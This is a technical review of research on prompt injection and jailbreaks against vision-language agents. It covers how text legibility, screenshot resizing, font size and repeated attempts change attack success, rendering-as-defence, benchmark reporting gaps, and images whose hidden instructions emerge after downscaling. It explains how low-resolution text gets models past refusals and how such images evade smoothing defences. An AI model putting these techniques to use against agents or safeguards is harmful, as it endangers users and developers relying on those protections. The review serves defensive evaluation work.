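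Passing a reading check shows only that the model can read the text when asked, often with a box marking the spot. An agent looking for the cheapest flight may overlook a line of small print that it could transcribe on request. Testers can narrow this gap by asking the model to transcribe the whole screen, with nothing marked. Zhao and colleagues instead searched the agent's own reasoning and actions for the hidden string. Their measure misses partial reading, because an agent can act on half a command without writing it out in full.

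Testers must decide how to count commands that a model could not read. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) excludes them because refusing an unread request doesn't demonstrate safety. One of its jailbreak tests used mirrored text, which the model had to reverse first. Qwen3-VL-8B failed to reconstruct 21.0% of the requests and complied with 24.3% of the rest. After training on typed examples of conflicting instructions, and with safety rules in its prompt, it failed to reconstruct only 3.6% and complied with 17.6% of the rest. If unread requests counted as safe behaviour, the compliance rates would be about 19% and 17%, and the improvement would shrink from about 7 percentage points to 2.

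Excluding unread requests means that each model is scored on a different set, and the requests that a model that reads poorly manages to reconstruct may be the easier ones. Sansoterra and colleagues therefore also publish the rate for the full set.

### Page width, type size and number of attempts

Whether a model can read a command affects the ASR, even for a model that ignores many commands it can read. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* tested Qwen on pages rendered at widths of 704, 876 and 1,280 pixels and with font sizes of 20, 26 and 32 CSS pixels. At a width of 876, going from the smallest font to the largest raised the replacement rate by more than 25 points. At a font size of 26, going from the narrowest page to the widest also raised it by more than 25 points. A larger font helped the attacker less when the resolution was already high.

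Qwen also scored lower on coarse pages when the documents contained no attack. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, was 42.21 at the coarsest setting and 48.72 at the default. A low ASR on coarse pages therefore comes partly from a loss of legibility that also affects the user's content.

That loss may not show up on simple questions. At the default setting, Qwen did almost as well on the original questions from images as from text (50.3 against 51.0). On new questions that required it to combine two passages, it scored 36.7 from images and 59.2 from text. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini and GLM did no worse from images than from text on those questions.

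Lowering image resolution can raise the success rate of some attacks. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, rendered 770 harmful requests at resolutions from 15 to 300 dots per inch (DPI) and measured both transcription accuracy and compliance. Compliance peaked at intermediate resolutions. At 30 DPI and below, models could read almost nothing and complied with almost nothing, while at 200 DPI and above they read nearly everything and mostly refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request when it was given as typed text, but complied with 42.9% at 60 DPI, where it transcribed 92% of the characters correctly.

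Song and colleagues suggest that deciphering poor text takes up capacity the model would otherwise use to judge the request. They tested many resolutions and reported each model's peak, which exaggerates the effect somewhat, but a rise from 0% to 42.9% is too large to be chance. The font-size curves that Balakrishnan and colleagues measured showed no clear peak. Song's requests were also jailbreaks, and none of these studies found the same peak for injected commands that compete with a user's task. Still, a developer who shrinks screenshots for safety could end up in a range where the model reads the text well but often fails to refuse what it should.

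Allowing more attempts can nearly close the gap between image and text attacks. The text-and-image comparison tested this on the same 90 documents, with 16 versions of each command, each on its own page. It ranked the versions on 30 documents, tried them in that order on the other 60, and counted an attack as successful if any of the first *k* worked. With one attempt, Qwen's ASR for appending was 37.4 points lower for images than for text. With eight attempts, the gap was 3.3 points. Formatting reached 100% in both forms. Gemini followed the same pattern for appending and formatting but continued to resist replacement in images, and GPT-5-nano's gap stayed large at every number of attempts.

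Placement and wording explain part of Qwen's earlier resistance. Append commands in images succeeded about 50% of the time when they had their own page and referred to the user's question, but 5% of the time when they sat inside the document. Repeating a formatting command once more on the page raised its success rate by 24.4 points. A single failed command is therefore weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve, even when the tester has confirmed that the model can read it.

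### Rendering text as a defence

If models obey text in images less often than plain text, a developer could convert untrusted text into images. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) propose this defence, which they call Pictionary, in *Render Before Reading*. The harness renders every document and tool result as an image of black text on white before the model receives it, while the system prompt and the user's request stay as text.

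In the first tests, six models were given a single harmless instruction, such as to reply with a certain word. They followed it almost every time, whether it arrived as text or in an image. When a typed instruction and one in an image contradicted each other, the models favoured the typed one by a factor of 2 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 300 (Kimi-K2.6). The models could read instructions in images and would follow them, but gave them less authority than typed ones.

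Zhang and colleagues then tested ten models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses banking, email, travel and chat tools while an attacker plants commands in the tool results. They used seven fixed attack templates, then much stronger attacks on the banking tasks. In the stronger attacks, one program learned to add short suffixes to a command, another wrote and refined whole templates, and seven human experts spent 144 hours looking for weaknesses, at a cost of about $20,000. The researchers replayed every attack they had found against each model in both forms and counted a task as compromised if any attack worked.

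| Model | Fixed templates: text → image | All discovered attacks: text → image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% → 0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% → 0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100% → 97.8% |

The two columns cover different sets of tasks, so the increase from left to right isn't due only to more attempts. The benefit of images under the strongest attacks ranges from very large for Haiku to negligible for Gemini. For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the difference is a single combination of task and attack goal.

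These results are consistent with the text-and-image comparison: rendering reduces attack success on average, a Claude Haiku model and the smaller GPT models benefit, and repeated attempts can succeed against Gemini. The two sets of results differ mainly in emphasis. Zhang and colleagues present rendering as a defence that holds up under adaptive attack, which is true of Haiku 4.5 but much less true of Kimi-K2.6. A developer would have to test rendering with the model in use before relying on it.

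Illegibility explains little of Pictionary's protection. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to transcribe rendered AgentDojo pages, and each model got at least 97.2% of the words right. Accuracy was lower for words that contained digits or belonged to addresses, at 92.7% for Haiku 4.5 and 92.5% for GPT-5.4 nano, and long account numbers caused many of the errors. An agent that misreads one digit sends the money to the wrong account, which AgentDojo counts as a failed attack. Counting attempts with wrong details as successes raised the image ASR by at most 6.2 points.

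The same errors make the defence less suitable for work that needs exact characters. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, rendering cut the success rate from 66% to 57% for Haiku 4.5 and from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%. On customer-service tasks, the loss was about two points or less for all three. Rendering also raised the cost of running the agents by 26% to 55%.

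Zhang and colleagues also had trouble with text size. A 12-point font on a page 1,024 pixels square substantially degraded GPT-5.4 mini's reading, so they chose 16 points. Putting long tool results into one tall image caused more trouble, because Anthropic's interface rejected images over 8,000 pixels and shrinking made others unreadable. In a test with long tool results, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite completed 83% of the user's tasks from text, 70% from several pages and 20% from one tall image. Its ASR was 1% with either image layout, so ASR alone would not have shown that the model could do little of its work with the tall image.

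The gap between text and images probably depends on how developers train models. Zhang and colleagues trained three open-weight models on 12,379 harmless instructions written in images, with no attacks in the training data, and the models' ASR for injected commands in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. The researchers did not train a comparison group on the same instructions as text, so some of the rise may come from the models becoming more obedient in general. Sansoterra and colleagues lowered ASR by training on typed text and images in which the user's request sometimes conflicted with a higher-priority instruction. With safety rules in the prompt, this cut the ASR of Qwen3-VL-4B on one set of written jailbreaks from 28.0% to 0%. On a harder set that splits the request between image and text, the ASR fell from 29.0% to 5.4%, but training only on image examples without conflicts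 left it at 22.6%.

Pictionary does not protect a screenshot agent, because the attacker's text is already part of an image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that training models to operate graphical interfaces could shrink the gap that the defence relies on. Screenshots also give the attacker more freedom, because the owner of a web page or an advertisement chooses the words, font, size and colour. Under Pictionary, the attacker chooses only the words and the developer chooses the rest. The attacks by Chen and colleagues, in which the attacker wrote on the image itself, are closer to the screenshot case.

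## Injection benchmarks whose attack rates depend on legibility

Agent benchmarks test every step of an attack, from the screenshot to the completed action, and people use their success rates to compare models. Illegible payloads lower those rates, and some benchmark papers omit the screenshot and font sizes needed to estimate the effect.

### A gap between 5.6% and 100%

Legibility could explain a difference in attack rates in *VPI-Bench*. On its Amazon replica, a desktop agent running Claude Sonnet 3.5 attempted the injected task in 5.6% of cases, while browser agents running six other models attempted it in every case. The desktop agent worked from screenshots, in which the pop-up text may have been too small to read. Cao and colleagues don't give the screenshot size, any resizing step, or the font size and contrast of the payloads, so readers can't calculate whether the text was legible.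 They did publish their code and web pages, so someone else could measure it.

The table gives the share of cases in which the agent attempted the malicious task, for four of the eight agents.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5.6% | 17.8% | 1.1% | 53.9% | 46.2% |
| Desktop, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 47.8% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 59.0% | 38.5% |
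| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23.3% | 41.7% |
| Browser, DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 56.7% |

The browser agents could read the pop-up text from the page's HTML. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model that attempted every pop-up attack on all three sites, so font size did not affect its results. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) left DeepSeek-V3's successor out of their screenshot tests because it has no image support.

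As with Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's defences and the different test cases could also explain part of the gap. Sonnet 3.5 ran only on the desktop, so comparing it with the browser agents also means comparing different models. Amazon had 60 desktop cases and 19 browser cases. In all 19 browser cases, the attack tried to make the agent fill in a form with the contents of a file from the user's Google Drive, and in some it then tried to make the agent edit or delete the file. In 18 of the desktop cases, the agent was told to fetch instructions or a script and carry them out on the user's computer, which may be easier for a model to recognise as an attack.

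Other results in the benchmark suggest that illegible text was not the main reason for Sonnet 3.5's 5.6%. Sonnet 3.7 attempted 47.8% of the same desktop cases, so it must have read at least that many payloads. If Sonnet 3.5 received the same images and read them about as well, it could also read at least 47.8% of the payloads, and it acted on at most 12% of those (5.6 divided by 47.8). UI-TARS, a small 7-billion-parameter model that works directly from screenshots, attempted 78.95% of the Amazon attacks, which matches 15 of the 19 browser cases. It could evidently read most of the pop-ups, though its screenshots may have been a different size.

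The logs don't show whether the agent could read the payload in the remaining cases. When an agent made no attempt, Cao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the run by whether the agent had recognised the attack. They told it to label a run "unrecognized" if the agent ignored the payload entirely, so this label doesn't separate payloads the model couldn't read from those it read and ignored. About a third of Sonnet 3.5's BBC cases are ambiguous in this way, compared with about 18% on Booking.com.

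The user's task can also change the attack rate as much as any change in image size. On the email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.7% of the malicious tasks when the user asked it to reply to emails and 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. Both sets of cases used the same malicious tasks, and nothing suggests that the text looked different. Cao and colleagues' explanation is that replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send something fits in better. An 80-point gap between two benchmarks, or between two agents on different tasks, is therefore not by itself evidence of a legibility problem.

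### How a better-sighted model can score worse

Suppose a benchmark puts 100 injections in front of a screenshot agent, and 40 of them are illegible to the model in the images it receives. If 15 of the other 60 succeed, the overall attack success rate (ASR) is 15%, and the ASR conditional on legibility is 25%. The conditional rate is closer to what people usually mean by resistance.

Now the developer releases a successor that accepts larger images and can read all 100 injections.

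| Model | Legible injections | ASR among legible injections | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 of 100 | 25% | 15% |
| Successor with the same resistance | 100 of 100 | 25% | 25% |
| Successor with better resistance | 100 of 100 | 20% | 20% |

If the successor resists injections no better than the original, its overall ASR is ten points higher. A successor that resists better, with a conditional rate of 20%, still scores worse than the original. To score better, it would need a conditional rate below 15%, a cut of more than two fifths from the original's 25%. In general, if the original can read a share *L* of the injections and follows a share *F* of those, a successor that reads all of them scores better only if it follows a share smaller than *L* × *F*.

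The arithmetic assumes that the successor follows the 40 newly legible injections as often as the other 60, which may be wrong. The font-size tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that some models act less often on small text even when they can read it. If the successor followed only 10% of the newly legible injections, its overall ASR would be 19%. The conditional rate is also based on fewer cases. A result of 15 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 37%, so a test of this size can't reliably distinguish conditional rates of 25% and 30%.

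Real comparisons can go wrong in this way even when the test stays the same. For instance, OpenAI changed its default image detail between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which would give the newer model much larger text on a 4K screen. The rise from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7 on *VPI-Bench* is probably not an example, since Anthropic documents the same image limits for both.

Excluding failed runs doesn't always change the conclusion. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected injections from live websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, supplied in four text formats. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML and 0.2% with the raw server response. But 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the raw ones ended in errors, because the pages were too long for some of the models. Khodayari and colleagues warn that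 low rates on those formats don't demonstrate resistance. Using the reported error counts to leave out the failed runs raises the HTML rate to about 1.4% and the raw rate to about 0.3%, so plain text remains the riskiest format by a wide margin.

### What the papers say about size

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 200 adversarial tasks on VisualWebArena, a set of working classifieds, forum and shopping sites. Agents take different routes through a site, and some never reach the attacker's listing. Wu and colleagues therefore start each run on the page with the attacker's content, because an attack success rate "would make no sense if the trigger is not even seen". This ensures that the payload gets into an image, but not that it is legible.

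Small type is hardly an issue in their own tests, though, because the attacker's text reaches the model as text, next to the screenshot, and their image attacks contain no words. The image attacks change the pixels of one product picture by at most 16 levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice. They hijacked agents in up to 67% of cases. Resizing could still weaken such an attack, since averaging neighbouring pixels tends to cancel small changes.

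A resizing step would fit into their method of analysis as a separate component. They draw the agent as a graph of components and weight each link by the highest ASR the attacker could reach through it if no later component were attacked. In their example, a captioning model passes on the attacker's goal in 80% of runs and the main model acts on captions half the time, so the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.4 across the main model. They call a component that lowers the weight "robustifying". Anything from the part of the page that the attacker controls starts with a weight of 1, whether or not the model can read it. In the hypothetical benchmark above, the method would therefore credit the model with the whole fall from 1 to 0.15. If resizing were a separate component, the weight would fall from 1 to 0.60 at the resizing step and from 0.60 to 0.15 at the model.

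*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) also builds on VisualWebArena. Evtimov and colleagues criticise earlier tests for giving the attacker too much power or for looking at single steps in isolation. The injections in *WASP* are posts on copies of GitLab and Reddit. An attacker who can only write a post mostly gets the site's own type sizes, so the screen and the harness largely determine how big the text is when it reaches the model. The text is also in the HTML, so the display affects *WASP* scores only for screenshot agents. Evtimov and colleagues concluded that researchers should demonstrate attacks that keep control of an agent more consistently. Some lapses in control could be due to legibility, for instance if the agent scrolls or leaves the page before it has read the whole post.

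Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In eight of the 41 scenarios, the agent operated a graphical interface through screenshots, and the attacker's text appeared in places such as sidebars and advertisements. Attempts in these scenarios succeeded 3.13% of the time, compared with 4.82% for agents that call tools and 2.51% for coding agents. The main text gives no screenshot size, font size or contrast. The models ran through their providers' own interfaces, so different image limits may have made the text size vary between models.

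Some models were more vulnerable in the screenshot scenarios than in the tool scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time with screenshots and 8.9% with tools, and attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.1% and 0.6% of the time. For these two models, any protection from illegible text was too small to offset whatever else made the screenshot scenarios easier to attack.

The organisers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. A screenshot attack that worked on one model must have been legible to it, but another model may receive a smaller image, so if the attack fails on that model, the cause could be either resistance or resizing.

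Other 2026 papers give more detail. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures optimised to steer web agents with written instructions in the same part of the page. *SALLIE* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks from a model's internal activations, describes its rendered text almost completely.

| Study | Size of the screenshot or image | Size of the injected content |
|---|---|---|
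| *VPI-Bench* | Not given | Not given |
| Dziemian and colleagues, main text | Not given | Not given |
| Dai and colleagues | 720p screenshots | A region of about 300 × 300 pixels |
| Zhao and colleagues, web-agent test | 1,920 × 1,080 browser window | A 512 × 512 image shown at full size |
| *SALLIE* | 800 × 400 pixels | 14-point monospaced text |

Dai and colleagues give the region their written attacks occupied but not the font size, which matters for one of their conclusions. On SeeAct, a web agent, a plain written instruction diverted the agent's next action in 16.0% to 22.7% of tasks, depending on the model, while the optimised picture did so in at least 95%. They take this as a sign that text attacks work less well on modern multimodal agents. All four models were small, with open weights, and may have either ignored the text or struggled to read a sentence squeezed into 300 pixels.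 The optimised picture's lead is too large for legibility to explain away, but the low rates for text are weak evidence about text attacks in general.

*SALLIE* also gives the line spacing, the margins and the file format (lossless PNG), and states that nothing rescaled the images except each model's own processing. A reader could redraw the images from this description. A paper that uses screenshots would also need to give the browser window's size in CSS pixels, the device pixel ratio, the colours of the text and background, the size of the delivered image, and whether the model received text from the page as well, but all of these details fit in a short paragraph.

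### Checks that expose the problem

Saving every image delivered to the model comes first, because a run contains many screenshots and the payload may appear in only one or two. One *VPI-Bench* experiment put the malicious message either in the agent's first screenshot or in a later one. Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections and Sonnet 3.7 to early ones. A tester who saved only the first screenshot would have no record of the late injections as the model received them.

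Next, testers can have the same model transcribe the saved images, with the precautions described in the previous section. They can then sort the runs into four groups by whether the payload was legible and whether the attack succeeded. For an agent that works only from screenshots, successes with illegible payloads should be rare. If there are many, the model probably got the text some other way, such as from page text or by zooming, or the transcription test was too strict. Either way, the conditional ASR would be wrong until the tester found the cause.

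Testing at several resolutions shows whether the result depends on the benchmark's screenshot size. The tester repeats the same attacks at several delivered widths, say 1,024, 1,280, 1,600 and 2,000 pixels, and keeps the browser window the same so that the page layout doesn't change. If transcription accuracy and ASR both level off by 1,280 pixels, the ASR at that level is a reasonable estimate of how often the attacks succeed when the model can read the text. If the ASR is still rising at the largest size, the benchmark hasn't measured the model's full vulnerability. If the ASR keeps rising after transcription accuracy has levelled off, this suggests that larger text is more persuasive or easier to use, not just easier to read.

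Running the main *VPI-Bench* experiment at four resolutions is feasible. The original took 94 compute-hours on one PC, not counting the models' own computing, so four runs would take fewer than 400. Only the desktop agents need a resolution sweep, so the actual total would be lower.

A benchmark can also check each attack before using it. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this while training a guard, a separate model that inspects web pages for injections while the agent works. An attacking model writes new payloads and inserts them into the page's HTML, its screenshot or both. A validator model then uses the payload, the attacker's goal, the HTML text and the screenshot to check whether the prompt is actually present in each place and to score from 1 to 4 how likely it is to redirect an agent. Samples that lack the payload where it should be, or that are too weak, are excluded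 from the guard's training. Without this filter, training could penalize the guard for passing a harmless page.

The validator confirms that the payload appears in the screenshot, but not that the agent can read it. The validator is always Gemini 3 Flash, regardless of the agent's model, and it sees screenshots at their original resolution, so text can pass even if the agent's harness would downscale it until it was illegible. The validator is also given the payload's wording, which makes the text easier to find. A benchmark could use the same filter to check legibility by having the model under test transcribe the image it receives, after any downscaling.

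*WARD* also shows how a zero can mislead. Cao and colleagues tested BrowseSafe, a guard that reads only HTML. It caught 94.77% of the attacks in a set that places them in the HTML, but 0% in a set of pop-ups that exist only in the screenshot. The 0% doesn't measure how well BrowseSafe recognises attacks, since the pop-ups were never in its input. An agent that couldn't see the pop-ups would also score zero, but on attack rate, where zero is the best possible score.

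Judging the screenshots by eye can't replace these checks. A different project also called *MIRAGE* (2026) generated injections for phone apps and tested five agents on them. A sample's visual realism didn't predict whether the attack succeeded.

### When an illegible injection is harmless

The overall ASR is the right figure for a fixed deployment, since an injection the agent can't read does nothing. Users of the hypothetical agent above face a 15% rate if the agent receives only screenshots and can't zoom in, the model, harness and display stay as they were in the test, and the attacker can't enlarge the text. An agent that reads forum posts on a virtual desktop of fixed size comes close to meeting these conditions. The overall ASR is also the right figure for choosing between two complete products, because a buyer gets the image settings along with the model.

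The argument weakens when the attacker controls the type size, as the designer of a pop-up or an advertisement does, because they can test several sizes on their own copy of the agent before publishing one. The 40 illegible injections in the example then mostly reflect the benchmark designers' choice of small type, and a real attacker would choose differently. The conditional rate of 25% is therefore the better forecast for such attacks.

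Text that is illegible in a screenshot can also still reach agents that read the page's text. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 injections on real websites, of which 1,358 used text one pixel high or smaller and 2,397 used colours too close to the background. No model could read one-pixel text in a screenshot, but screenshot agents may be able to read some of the low-contrast text. The study counted a contrast ratio below 4.5 as hidden, a threshold meant for human eyes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed even very faint text in Chen and colleagues' tests. Most of the injections target crawlers and scrapers rather than screenshot agents, so the counts are better evidence of how people hide text than of the danger to any particular agent.

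Injections can also stay on a page long enough for the deployed agent to change. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of pages where they had found injections in October 2025. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. A payload that today's agent can't read may well still be on the page when the developer switches to a model that accepts larger images, and the earlier test would not have revealed the risk.

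## Laboratory tests of images whose hidden text appears after downscaling

Downscaling can also make text legible that a model did not report at full size. A newer kind of image hides text in broad areas of light and dark, which remain after downscaling with any common kernel, whereas classical image-scaling attacks rely on a few altered pixels. In laboratory tests, models read the hidden text in more than half of these newer images after an 8:1 reduction. The effect mostly disappears at the ratios used for real screenshots.

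### One object at full size, another when shrunk

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution Attack*, made pictures that show one object at 512 × 512 pixels and a dog at 64 × 64. They used a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In most steps, they ran the model with two prompts, one for each object, and combined the coarse layout of light and dark from the dog result with the fine details from the other.

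An image counted as a success only if a classifier identified the visible object at full size and the dog after downscaling. Success rates ranged from 43.6% to 71.4% across five standard classifiers. LLaVA 1.5, an early open-weight VLM, gave both expected answers in 63.6% of cases when asked for the subject of the picture.

The full-size pictures were also shrunk, because most of these classifiers accept only 224 × 224 pixels. One of them, ResNet-50, still named the visible object 68.5% of the time, so halving the picture usually did not expose the dog.

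### What counts as success in the SISS test

Zhao and colleagues extended the idea to written instructions and named the effect scale-induced semantic shift (SISS). They turned each payload into a black-on-white stencil and used it to guide an image generator in drawing a textured scene, such as woven fabric or dense foliage. They kept the images in which the model Qwen2.5-VL reported the text at 64 × 64 pixels but not at 512 × 512. They retrained part of the generator on those images and repeated the cycle. The share of new images that passed this filter rose from 29.52% to 65.38% over two rounds.

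The test set pairs 30 payloads with 10 scenes, which makes 300 images. Zhao and colleagues fixed the images before showing them to any of the four closed models under test. Each model received every image at both sizes, with a request to describe it and report any text. Gemini 3 Pro then compared the answer with the payload, without seeing the image. For a reduced size of *r* × *r* pixels,

success = payload not reported at 512 × 512 **and** payload reported at *r* × *r*.

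Under this ASR, an attack counts as successful if the model transcribes the payload, even if the model would never follow it. An attack counts as a failure if the model reports the text at both sizes, so the share of images whose text is legible at the small size may be higher than the ASR.

At 64 × 64, the ASR was 60.33% for GPT-4o, 57.67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash. An existing generator, built to hide QR codes in pictures, averaged 41.08% without retraining, so much of the effect does not require it. A fourth round of retraining lowered the ASR on all four models, including to 38.67% for Claude. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the generator becoming too specialised.

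### How much shrinking it takes

Zhao and colleagues shrank the same 300 images to three other sizes.

| Size after shrinking | Reduction from 512 pixels | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8:1 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4:1 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3:1 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5:1 | 5.60% |

The models differed most at 128 pixels, where the attack success rate was 30.7% for Claude and 7.0% for Gemini. Some successes at the larger sizes could be due to chance, because a model can describe the same picture differently each time.

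Real screenshots shrink much less than 8:1. Anthropic's limits for older Claude models shrink a 1080p screenshot by only 1.3:1, so a picture 512 pixels wide in it would shrink to 388 pixels, wider than the largest reduced size in the test. At 3:1, the ratio for a 4K screenshot shrunk to 1,280 pixels wide, the picture is 171 pixels wide, and the table suggests an ASR between about 7% and 18%. To reach 8:1, the 4K screenshot would have to shrink to 480 × 270, a quarter of the pixels in the smallest size that Anthropic recommends.

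High-density screens make the attack even harder. On a laptop with a device pixel ratio of 2, the browser draws a 512-pixel-wide picture across 1,024 device pixels. If the harness then shrinks the screenshot from 2,880 to 1,280 pixels wide, the picture ends up 455 pixels wide, close to its original size.

Uploaded files can shrink much more. The older Claude limits would reduce a square image from 8,000 pixels a side to 1,092, a ratio of 7.3:1. The attacker would need a generator that could produce fine texture at 8,000 pixels a side, since enlarging a 512-pixel image would add none.

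The falling rates in the table probably understate what an attacker could do at 3:1 or 4:1, because Zhao and colleagues selected and trained for success at 64 pixels, then tested the same images at the other sizes. A generator trained for 171 pixels might do better at that size. They also shrank the images themselves, with the Lanczos kernel, so the table shows the effect of a given amount of shrinking but not how often deployed products shrink images that much.

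### Other hidden-text tests disagree

Two other groups used the same kind of QR-code generator but got very different results. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) introduced HC-Bench, a benchmark that includes 56 images with hidden words. None of the eleven models tested read more than 1.78% of the words when asked directly about the full-size images. When the images were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model read at least 91%.

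Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, later ran newer models on the same 56 images. They also collected 1,076 images with hidden text, mostly profile photos, from a working content-moderation system. They scored transcripts of these images from 0 to 100 by similarity to the true text. The table gives results at full size, at one eighth of the width and height, and at 40 × 40 pixels.

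| Model | HC-Bench words read: full → 1/8 → 40 px | Moderation images, score: full → 1/8 → 40 px |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.4% → 19.6% → 8.9% | 22.3 → 22.4 → 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4% → 33.9% → 19.6% | 18.2 → 27.9 → 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.8% → 12.5% → 12.5% | 8.3 → 8.1 → 6.3 |

Shrinking the images helped all three models on HC-Bench, but far less than Li and colleagues reported. On the moderation images, it helped Gemini but not GPT-6 Astra. Almost all of the moderation images mix Chinese and Latin characters, which may have hurt some models' performance.

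Li and colleagues' scoring might explain the disagreement. When a model failed the direct question, they asked again with the hidden word in the question, and if they counted a "yes" as correct for the shrunken images, the scores would be too high. Image size doesn't explain it, because HC-Bench images shrunk to one eighth of their size fall mostly within the range that Li and colleagues used. Two people whom Peng and colleagues allowed to squint recovered only 35.7% of the words on average, which also makes a score near 100% hard to accept. The lower figures are probably the better guide to current models, and they suggest that the 58.75% from SISS may not carry over to models newer than those Zhao and colleagues tested.

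*Chameleon* reports higher success rates but gives weaker evidence about hidden text, because an attack could count as successful if it changed the model's classification or decision, even if the model read no words. The attack makes random changes to the pixels of a large image, then adjusts them based on replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model tested. The abstract gives an attack success rate of 84.5%, while the results section gives 87% and 91% for two search methods, on a set of 20 images.

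The attack in *Chameleon* had nearly the same success rate with the nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic kernels, at 86% to 92%. *Chameleon* presents this as a sign that the attack works across resizing methods. But these kernels use different pixels, so the changes to the images may have confused the model even without downscaling. Testing the same images at full size would show whether they did.

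### An agent told to look for hidden text

Zhao and colleagues also placed their images on a web page with ordinary form controls and ten attacker-controlled elements. They counted how often an agent stated the hidden instruction and how often it took an action that served the attacker.

| Agent's model | Noticed the text: baseline → SISS | Acted for the attacker: baseline → SISS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.33% → 67.67% | 2.33% → 4.00% |
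| GPT-4o | 12.67% → 30.33% | 1.67% → 3.67% |

The baseline was probably a set of images from one of the earlier generators, since agents found hidden text in those too. If each agent ran once on all 300 images, Gemini acted for the attacker in 12 runs with SISS images and 7 with the baseline, while GPT-4o did so in 11 runs with SISS images and 5 with the baseline. Chance could easily produce differences of five or six runs, so the test is only weak evidence that SISS images change what agents do. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that they did not demonstrate reliable hijacking.

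The test is even weaker evidence about downscaling. The page showed each picture at its full 512 × 512 pixels in a 1,920 × 1,080 window. Under OpenAI's documented limits for GPT-4o, the picture would shrink to about 364 × 364 pixels, a size at which the earlier test found almost no effect. Gemini nevertheless detected the text in two thirds of the runs.

A more likely explanation is that the agent was instructed to inspect the image for hidden text and to identify that text as part of its main task. Some of the attacker's elements on the page also matched the hidden instructions, which may have helped the agent guess them. An agent with an ordinary task, such as comparing prices, would have less reason to search a photograph of foliage for words.

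### Why averaging fails against coarse shapes

Area averaging stops classical attacks by diluting the few pixels that carry the hidden content. In a SISS image, every pixel inside a letter contributes a little to the hidden shape, so averaging adds these contributions together.

Suppose the letters are darker than their surroundings by *c* brightness levels, and the scene's texture makes individual pixels vary by about *τ* levels. Averaging blocks of *k* × *k* pixels leaves *c* unchanged as long as the strokes are wider than a block. If the texture varies independently from pixel to pixel, averaging divides its variation by *k*. The letters then stand out from the texture by

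contrast ratio = *k* × *c* / *τ*.

With *c* = 20 and *τ* = 40, the ratio is 0.5 at full size, 1.5 after a 3:1 reduction and 4 after 8:1. Neighboring pixels in real textures vary less independently, so the gain would be smaller, but shrinking would still weaken the camouflage more than the letters.

The experiments by Peng and colleagues support this account. Blurring the moderation images without changing the number of visual tokens raised the score of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B from 26.4 to 39.3. When they limited the model to 64 tokens per image, stronger blurring raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0. Raising the contrast without removing texture did not improve the score. Having fewer tokens may also help, but the experiments could not fully separate that effect from the effect of losing fine detail.

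Zhao and colleagues tested the standard defences on a separate set of 100 images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read the images and another Qwen model judged the answers, so these rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Defence | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Area resampling | 67% |
| Median filter | 67% |
| Light Gaussian blur | 67% |
| JPEG compression, then area resampling | 69% |
| Masking random parts of the image | 68% |

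All the smoothing defences discard fine detail but keep the broad layout of light and dark. JPEG compression does the same, because it stores the average brightness of each small block more accurately than the variation inside it. A blur wide enough to erase the letters would also erase most of the scene.

This is consistent with the finding by Quiring and colleagues that area averaging forces an attacker to draw the hidden picture visibly over the original. SISS does so, but disguises the letters as folds and shadows in the scene.

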